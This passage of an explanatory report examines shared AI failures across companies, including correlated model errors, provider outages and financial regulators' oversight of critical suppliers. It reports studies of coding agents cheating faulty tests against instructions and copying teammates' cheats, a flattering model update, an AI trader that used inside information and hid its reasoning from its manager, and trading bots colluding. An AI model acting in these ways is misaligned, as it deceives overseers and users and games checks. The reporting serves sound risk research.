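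Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that partly copy what the others do. If each agent adds half of the others' average harm to its own, all the averages double, and the expected shortfall in the earlier example rises from 22 to 44. Copying that increases in a crisis also creates a shared risk where there was none, which constant copying does not. Suppose every agent uses a different model and has an average harm of 2. The agents normally ignore each other, but in a crisis, which has a 1% chance, each adds 90% of the others' average harm to its own. Average harm in a crisis is then 20, and the expected shortfall is 5.6.

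Nobody has tested the assumption that AI agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI models without special instructions followed the crowd less than finance professionals had.

The theorems follow from their assumptions, but the numbers are not estimates of real risks, because the inputs here and in the monograph are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee regard estimating these inputs as the main unsolved problem, because a group of agents may have had only one shared shock, or none. An observer who knows only the total harm also cannot easily tell whether it came from a shared fault, from spreading or from copying, which call for different remedies.

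### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

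Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's hire is worth the following amount on average.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
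| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gets a better result with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both used their own recruiters. The firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up from the same list, which may be wrong. A separate recruiter might catch a good candidate whom the list had ranked too low.

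Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Some common ranking models meet both conditions, but in others sharing an algorithm does no harm.

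The loss is often small. In one example with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. The loss can also disappear if the algorithm improves slightly. In the example in the table, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm if it put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%.

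Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit to the loss in a more general version of this model. When each firm chooses its own source of advice, the firms together get at least half the total value that the best possible set of choices would produce. This holds if no candidate has a negative value and each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They consider the result reassuring, but a loss of up to half would still be serious, and the limit does not cover outages or faulty updates.

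### One good model or many different ones

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of people are left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The paper also questions the assumption that separate decision-makers make independent mistakes. Recruiters at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, so replacing them with one algorithm may remove less diversity than it seems to. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

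A single algorithm could combine the information that separate ones would have used. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, a pooled algorithm chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and a shared algorithm without pooled information did worst. They accept that pooling may be impractical. They also warn that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If the first few candidates of an unfamiliar type do badly, it may give low rankings to everyone like them, and no firm will discover the mistake.

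The argument about fixed jobs does not apply to most other uses of AI. When a firm rejects one candidate, the job remains open to someone else, but an error in one hospital's patient summaries does not prevent the same error at another hospital.

The stronger argument for sharing is that one good model may make fewer mistakes in total, and a provider's correction can reach everyone who uses it. Suppose deployers who each used a different, weaker model would have an average harm of 4, all of it independent. Switching to the shared model in the earlier example would lower average harm to 3 but raise expected shortfall from 4 to 22. Sharing would be better if only total harm mattered, but it could be worse if harm to everyone at once did much more damage than the same harm spread over many years, as with banks that fail together. A quick correction reduces *M*, the harm from each shock, which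 weakens the case against sharing. But the correction is also an update that reaches everyone at once, so it needs testing too.

Better models may also become more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe the effect with a formula from statistics. If *N* models each make errors with variance *v*, and any two models' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

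*rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*N*

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Suppose a new generation halves *v* from 4 to 2 but raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.6. Testing one model at a time would show that each is more accurate, but not that the part that adding models cannot remove has risen from 0.8 to 1.2.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which AI traders replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as their share grew. In a severe test, all of them read comments claiming that the figure they had been given for the true value was 25–30% too high and telling them to act on the lower value. The average pricing error in a market with only AI traders then reached five to seven times the baseline. With mixed comments, prices still tracked the true value better than they did with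 random traders alone. Whether the traders' agreement made prices more or less accurate therefore depended on whether their shared information was right.

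## What evidence is there that AI failures are shared across companies?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematical models and simulations. Researchers have also tested real AI systems for shared mistakes, and outages and updates have shown what happens when something goes wrong at a provider.

### People whom every system fails

If one bank's software wrongly rejects a borrower, the damage is limited as long as another bank's accepts them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same individuals, but its results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed.

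*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) then examined results from 2020 to 2022 for nine commercial systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised spoken commands, identified emotions in faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Three competing systems processed each of 11 datasets, and in every dataset all three were wrong about the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were unrelated.

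On one dataset of spoken-digit recordings, Microsoft's system got 21.7% wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or 2.7%, of the recordings. In fact, all three failed on 12.9%.

Improving one system did little to correct the errors that all of them shared. When a system improved, on average only 10% of its corrections were to items that both its competitors also got wrong, although these items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. A company could not have told from its own falling error rate that most of the people whom every system failed were no better off.

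Expecting AI models to make unrelated errors is a demanding standard, however, because human experts also tend to make the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease and found that the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about the same patient.

### Different models, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, using two public leaderboards that rank language models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

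On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A deployer that switched from one to the other would have kept nearly all the same mistakes.

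Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. On the larger one, models with the same basic design agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models on the smaller leaderboard, and 5 points more often on the larger.

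Better models can agree more often when they are both wrong and still share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 40% of those cases, so they share a mistake on 8% of all questions. Two stronger models that are both wrong on 5% of questions, and agree in 80% of those cases, share a mistake on only 4%. But if a company uses one of the strong models to check the other, their matching answers will look like confirmation in 80% of the cases where both are wrong.

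Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a version where each firm had one vacancy, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model. They made the best hires when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

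### Tests of newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three competing companies' models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers. On one test, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been unrelated.

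The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If *n* judges have errors with average correlation *r*, they provide about as much statistical information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *n* at 3 and *r* at 0.56, that is about 1.4. Frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, made quite different mistakes from the frontier models, but many more of them.

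*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would. The 0.56 figure comes from different tasks and models, but its closeness to 0.68 suggests that using a competitor's model may add less independence than a deployer would expect.

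*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation would arise among any well-informed forecasters, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction.

Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard formula based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen compares this to a known weakness in how banks priced collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), where a correlation that fitted ordinary losses was too low for rare, large ones. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake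 in the official answer would also look like a failure by all 67 models.

Some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests may have little to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended heavily on one small model. Two models that tend to guess C will give some of the same wrong answers even if they have no misconception in common. Letter preference cannot explain Chen's result, because the maths problems had no answer letters.

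Models may also share wrong answers because some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for how often each model erred and how strongly the other models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. Pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than expected, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. Part of this excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model. Those questions would still put a deployer at risk, because its backup model would fail on them too.

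Tieman and Markou may also have found a way to choose a better backup model. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' ordinary writing shared. The pairs that shared the least showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

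### How much a second model helps

Shared errors reduce the benefit of using several models, by an amount that depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

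In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers each independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding tools, using models from several providers and three programming languages, and ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were unrelated. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

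But when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority result, average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. Diversity can therefore be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. A backup that shares some of the main model's errors can still catch many of the others.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

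The models in these tests had no contact with one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether AI agents copy each other's misconduct. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models.

Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by several tests, one of which was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass the faulty test only by tailoring its code to that test, which the instructions forbade, but agents could also report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The table gives results from several of these experiments.

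| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

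These results are weak evidence of contagion between companies, because companies do not normally let their agents read each other's work. They are more relevant where agents from several companies use the same public code or work on a shared platform. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Another of Vaid's results applies more directly to separate companies. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and without having seen another agent's work, only 4 of 68 did. Many companies could easily include such a sentence in their instructions. If they used the same model, their agents might all start to cheat without any contact between them. The companies would then have a common exposure, but each would see only that its own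 code had passed the tests.

### Outages, an update and a withdrawal

On 23 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's Claude models began to fail more often. According to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), the tracking site and Anthropic both reported the problem at 09:50 UTC. Anthropic identified the cause within 8 minutes and deployed a fix within 18. Service looked normal again after 78 minutes. The errors affected Anthropic's small models as well as its most advanced ones, so a deployer whose backup was another Claude model was poorly protected. The timeline does not include how many companies lost service or what it cost them.

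Claude had another outage ten days earlier. *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the outage affected Anthropic's own products, the interface that deployers use, and the connectors that link Claude to other software. A separate outage at Microsoft had already caused most requests through the Microsoft 365 connector to fail. A company that used this connector was therefore exposed to failures at both suppliers.

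A faulty update took longer to recognise. In late April 2025 an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had reached users by 25 April, and many complained publicly over the following weekend. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. It had no specific test for flattery before the launch.

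OpenAI's testers had the first hint of the problem, but the clearest evidence came from the public. User ratings measure this harm poorly because people often like being flattered. The episode is limited evidence of a failure across companies, because those that had built products on a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o did not receive the update. It mainly shows that a fault can pass a provider's tests and reach very many people within days.

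From 12 June to 1 July 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Nobody had to detect this failure, but it lasted 19 days, so deployers could not wait for it to end as they could with a 78-minute outage. They needed a substitute, either an older Anthropic model or one from a competitor. Judging how well they coped would require figures on how many switched, which models they chose, and how their products performed afterwards.

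### How many companies could one failure reach?

The insurance report cited earlier estimates that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If so, a complete outage at the largest would interrupt more than a quarter of all deployments. The harm would depend on what those deployments do, since one may summarise meetings and another may help doctors decide which patients to see first.

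Some companies reduce their dependence on one provider by using a routing service, which sends each request to whichever model seems most suitable. Chen describes businesses that spread their work across hundreds of models from dozens of providers. But the router then becomes a shared dependency, which a company would miss if it looked only at the names of its models. Chen reached the 67 models through OpenRouter, and Tieman and Markou used the same service for 29 of their 38.

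Exact counts are hard to obtain because the information is scattered. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no single company in the AI supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know those weaknesses. Both may also keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons.

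### The missing case

The evidence for shared errors is strong, because researchers have found them in commercial products, in leading models from competing providers, and on several kinds of task. Shared outages are beyond dispute. But none of these studies or incidents involved large losses at many companies whose own checks had found nothing wrong, as happened with mortgage securities. The outages were obvious to everyone affected, and the errors in the experiments harmed nobody.

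The study by Toups and colleagues comes closest to showing that AI failures are shared across companies. The products it tested were on sale and failed on the same items, but each company could see only its own error rate. The test used research datasets, so it does not show how such failures affect real customers.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because this kind of harm would be hard to find. Suppose 500 lenders each assess 1,000 good applicants a year and wrongly reject about 20 of them. That number will often vary by 4 or 5 from year to year by chance. If a flaw in a shared model causes each lender to reject 2 more, no lender is likely to notice, but wrongful rejections across all 500 rise from 10,000 to 11,000. If the ordinary mistakes are unrelated, the total should vary by only about 100, so an increase of 1,000 would be unmistakable to anyone who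 could add up the lenders' records.

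## What are financial authorities doing about banks' reliance on the same AI providers?

Public bodies have examined companies' reliance on the same AI most closely in finance, because financial supervisors already collect records from thousands of firms and have a duty to look for risks those firms share. Supervisors have begun to track which firms use AI and who supplies it, and the EU and Britain can now oversee some technology suppliers directly.

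### How far AI has spread in finance

Most of the 85 EU banks surveyed in spring 2023 were neither using AI nor planning to use it soon. Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the European Systemic Risk Board, said in her speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026) that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI by October 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 survey asked about particular tasks and Lagarde's figure appears to count any use.

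Most of these uses leave people in charge. Banks apply AI most often to customer support, fraud detection, money laundering checks, and sorting clients into groups. In a 2026 survey, only 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

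Figures on suppliers are scarcer and older. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms in 2024, the top three cloud providers received 73% of firms' mentions in that category, and the top three model providers received 44% in theirs. These shares don't measure how much of a firm's work would stop if a supplier failed.

Firms that use AI for different tasks can still share a risk if they depend on the same few providers of models and cloud computing, as Weistroffer (2026) argues in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a paper for the ECB. If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses it to answer customers, the same wrong answer is unlikely to affect both, but an outage would. Banks are also exposed when they lend to companies whose own business depends on AI. Weistroffer's paper calls for better data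 on AI use, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

### Five sources of risk and eleven features of AI

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025) is the fullest official analysis, and comes from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board. It lists five sources of systemic risk and the features of AI that make each one worse. The table gives one of its examples for each source.

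| Source of systemic risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Firms owe money on demand but own assets that are slow to sell | Users discover a flaw in a model and all rush to sell what it had advised them to buy |
| Common exposure | Many firms face the same risk | Firms that use the same model share its errors |
| Interconnectedness | Firms have complex links with each other | A few AI providers become hubs that connect everyone |
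| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers offer a critical service | New models cost so much to develop that few rivals appear, and switching is expensive |
| Leverage | Borrowing amplifies booms and busts | Similar models react to a shock in the same way, and faster than people would |

They considered 11 existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems worsened all five sources of risk. The small number of providers and the similarity of their models each worsened four. Uncertainty about AI's legal status worsened only one, by creating the possibility that a court ruling could disable a provider that has few substitutes.

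The report's summary lists the features "in order of importance", but the order largely reflects how many of the five sources each feature affects. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that their table does not measure how intense the risks are, and that a feature affecting two sources could be more dangerous than one affecting four. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, is seventh on their list. Less than a year later, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

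Jon Danielsson, whose work on endogenous risk came up earlier, raises the more basic objection that a list of AI triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. A trigger, such as a faulty model or a cyberattack, can start a crisis, but whether it does depends largely on the condition of the financial system at the time. Suppose an error in a shared model leads investors to undervalue a bond by 1%. Investors who have borrowed nothing can wait for the price to recover, but the ten banks in the earlier fire-sale example, with assets of 20 times their capital, would have to sell at once.

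The objection applies only partly to Cecchetti and colleagues, who start from liquidity and leverage and then ask what AI adds to them. But they support most of the links with plausible stories rather than measurements. For example, they explain how similar models could make leverage more dangerous but do not estimate how much borrowed money is invested on advice from similar models. A supervisor would need that figure to tell a serious danger from a remote one.

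### What the committee proposed

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing macroprudential tools are sufficient, as long as regulators adjust them. They describe the adjustments in more detail in a shorter version of their work. Capital requirements for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, mistakes and failed systems, should take account of more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. Liquidity rules assume that customers will withdraw a certain share of each type of deposit within 30 days, and regulators may need to raise those shares if AI makes bank runs faster. Authorities may also need to extend the circuit breakers that exchanges already use, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, to more markets.

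Under other proposals, central banks may have to lend to more kinds of firm, more quickly, and could use AI to run their lending facilities when people would be too slow. Investment funds whose strategies come from AI could also have to carry a label saying so. Supervisors should ideally build their own AI systems, because otherwise they may come to depend on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2007.

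The boldest proposal is to make AI providers bear a share of the losses if their systems cause harm. Investors expect something similar from hedge fund managers, who often have to keep most of their own wealth in their funds. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the law would first have to settle who is responsible when AI plays a part in causing harm. They also accept that EU macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

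Their answer is also less certain than the "yes" suggests. In the shorter version, they call an adjustment of existing tools "likely sufficient", but add that the concentration of providers, the similarity of models and a rise in cyberattacks may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. The first two make AI a common exposure, so the existing tools may be weakest against the risks that most need a system-wide supervisor.

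### How authorities oversee suppliers directly

A bank remains responsible for the services it buys, and must check its suppliers and plan for their failure. But one bank has little influence over a cloud company with thousands of financial customers. The EU and Britain have therefore given authorities direct powers over critical third parties, suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and mark those that support critical or important functions. A function qualifies if its disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances or services. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine the registers and designate critical suppliers. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt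 financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

A 2023 law lets Britain's Treasury designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together, under detailed rules that took effect in January 2025.

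| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can demand documents, investigate and inspect premises | Regulators can demand documents, order expert reviews and investigate |
| Testing | Overseers assess the supplier's own tests, and suppliers may have to join simulated attacks on banks | The supplier must test itself against severe disruption and rehearse its response with customers |
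| Orders | Recommendations only | Regulators can direct the supplier to act |
| Sanctions on the supplier | Daily fines for refusing information or inspections | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms, but no fines |

The EU can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could therefore owe €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, roughly half a percent of its annual turnover.

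The fines do not apply to a supplier that provides all the information but rejects the overseers' advice. It has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not, and the overseers can make an inadequate answer public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. British regulators can also stop a supplier from serving financial firms. These threats are hard to carry out because a critical supplier is one that its customers cannot easily do without.

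### Who is on the lists

In November 2025 the EU authorities designated 19 suppliers. These included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies SAP and Oracle, the data company Bloomberg, and telecoms companies such as Orange.

Britain's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury designated one subsidiary each of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, including Google's regional cloud business (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). On 17 November it added five more suppliers, including Bloomberg and the asset manager BlackRock, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

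In August 2026, before the second British group, Nagaraj and Lee wrote that no authority had designated a foundation model provider. That is true of companies whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But both lists include Google's cloud business, through which Google sells access to the Gemini models it develops. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, and sell access to other companies' models through their clouds.

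The lists therefore cover part of the supply chain for AI. Suppose a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. Overseers can ask Amazon how it keeps the service running and what it would do if a data centre failed. But Anthropic trains the model and decides how a new version behaves, and overseers have no direct power over Anthropic. They could try to influence Anthropic through Amazon, since British rules require a critical third party to manage risks from its own suppliers. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, Amazon's designation may help only to the extent that Anthropic runs the model on Amazon's computers.

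The criteria help explain why widespread use has not led to designation. Both regimes give weight to how important a service is to its customers, and summarising documents or drafting emails would count for little. This is sensible, since losing those uses in an outage would mostly be a nuisance. But banks could move the same model into more important work much faster than authorities can respond. The EU based its first list on registers that firms had submitted more than six months earlier, and Britain took about three years from passing its law to designating the first supplier.

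Designating AI providers as critical third parties could help with problems other than outages. British rules require a critical third party to keep updates from disrupting its most important services. If a model provider were designated, regulators could ask how it tests a new version before releasing it to every bank. The requirement to report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers might also cover a harmful change in a model's behaviour, though regulators wrote the rules mainly with cyberattacks and outages in mind.

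### Cyberattacks and outages

Authorities treat cyberattacks as the most urgent danger from AI. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde said in her October speech that the latest models had completed every step of a simulated 32-step cyberattack that models from late 2025 could only partly complete. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned that the time between the first use of a software flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. Banks that use the same software and need five days to test and install a fix would be safe if attacks took weeks to spread, but all of them would be exposed if attacks spread within hours.

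UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, interpreted the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* to mean that cyber risk is not new, but that the most advanced AI could change its speed, scale and economics. The Bank also confirmed that it would consult on new rules for how firms manage cyber and technology risks. *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack and was planning to write to their chief executives.

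There is strong evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, but a simulated attack does not show how much damage a real one would do to the financial system. Banks' defenders also use AI, and an attack that stops one bank's payments becomes systemic only if it spreads or customers of other banks panic.

Authorities can learn about outages from real events. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The update didn't involve AI, but it shows how one supplier's mistake can disrupt many industries within hours. It did not cause a financial crisis, so it is better evidence of the risk of widespread disruption than of financial collapse.

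Lagarde's other example was the withdrawal of two Anthropic models under American export controls in June 2026. Access to the general-use model returned within weeks, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Oversight of suppliers would have done little about this, because European and British authorities can require a provider to prepare for a fire or a software fault, but not to disobey its own government. Banks can protect themselves only by having a substitute ready, preferably one that is subject to a different government or that they can run on their own computers.

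### Similar models and similar trades

Authorities have much less evidence that similar models will lead firms to buy and sell at the same time. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board warns that this could amplify price movements, but it infers the danger from how markets work and has not observed it. In her speech, Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model playing a trader acted on inside information and hid its reasoning from its manager. She also cited simulations in which AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. Neither the experiment nor the simulations tested whether models from the same provider would all sell in a crisis.

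In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in American share prices. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were affected, but they fear that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of the financial system.

It is also unclear how much AI would add to existing herding. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that finance professionals learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that the four largest suppliers of risk management software have more than half the market. Replacing four similar programs with one AI model may remove little diversity. The studies described earlier had mixed results. In one, AI traders amplified a shared error, but in another, AI models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did.

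Only 5% of asset managers let AI trade, which is some reassurance for now. But that figure counts managers, not the money they control, and a small group can cause trouble if it has borrowed heavily and must sell in a thin market. In Britain's 2022 crisis, the funds in the most urgent trouble made up only 10–15% of their market. People who take an AI model's advice before trading can also end up making the same trades, and the 5% would not include them if they made the final decision.

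The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) states that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms expand their use of advanced AI. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. A committee of British MPs criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

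Such a test could provide much of the missing evidence and answer part of Danielsson's objection. In the Bank's earlier system-wide exercise, fund managers had to predict what they would do in a crisis. Firms that use AI agents could instead run the actual agents through the scenario many times and record what the agents sell. The Bank could combine the results with each firm's borrowing and cash needs, then estimate whether similar decisions would only move prices or also force others to sell.

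## Who could see AI risks that are spread across many companies?

Suppose an AI model drops the word "not" from one in every 20,000 document summaries it writes. Five hundred companies each use it for 2,000 summaries a month, so each can expect about one case every ten months. In a typical month, about 452 companies see no case, 45 see one, and two see two or more. A company that sees one will probably take it for one of the odd mistakes that AI models make. But across all 500 companies, the fault occurs about 50 times a month, so anyone who could see every case would have about a dozen within a week.

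Some shared faults are much easier to notice. Suppose an update makes the model drop the word in one out of every 100 uses. Each company then has about 20 cases a month, but it may blame its own software or the instructions it gave the model. If all 500 companies spend two working days looking for the cause, they waste 1,000 working days in total. They only need to hear that others have the same problem, which they might learn from the provider's status page or an online forum without anyone adding up their cases.

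Somebody has to collect cases from different companies to detect the rare fault, because each company has little reason to suspect anything on its own. Similarly, each bank that dealt with Archegos saw only its own part of Archegos's total positions. The table compares three candidates for collecting these cases with the option of having nobody do it.

| | What they can see | Their incentives | What they can do |
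|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Requests and answers on its own servers | Wants a reliable product, but may lose customers or lawsuits by disclosing a fault | Correct the model for everyone |
| A public supervisor | Whatever providers and deployers report | Has no product to protect, but may want the data for other purposes | Depends on the law |
| A sector regulator | Harm to customers or patients in one sector | Answers for its own sector only | Give orders to deployers, but seldom to providers |
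| Deployers alone | Their own cases | Pay for their own protection, and gain little by warning others | Check the model's work, switch models or use staff instead |

### What the provider knows

If all million uses run on the provider's servers, the provider has all 50 faulty summaries. Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might require providers to look for system-wide risks, because regulators may lack the expertise that the major providers' staff are likely to have. Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded the research, although Reed and colleagues take responsibility for the views in it.

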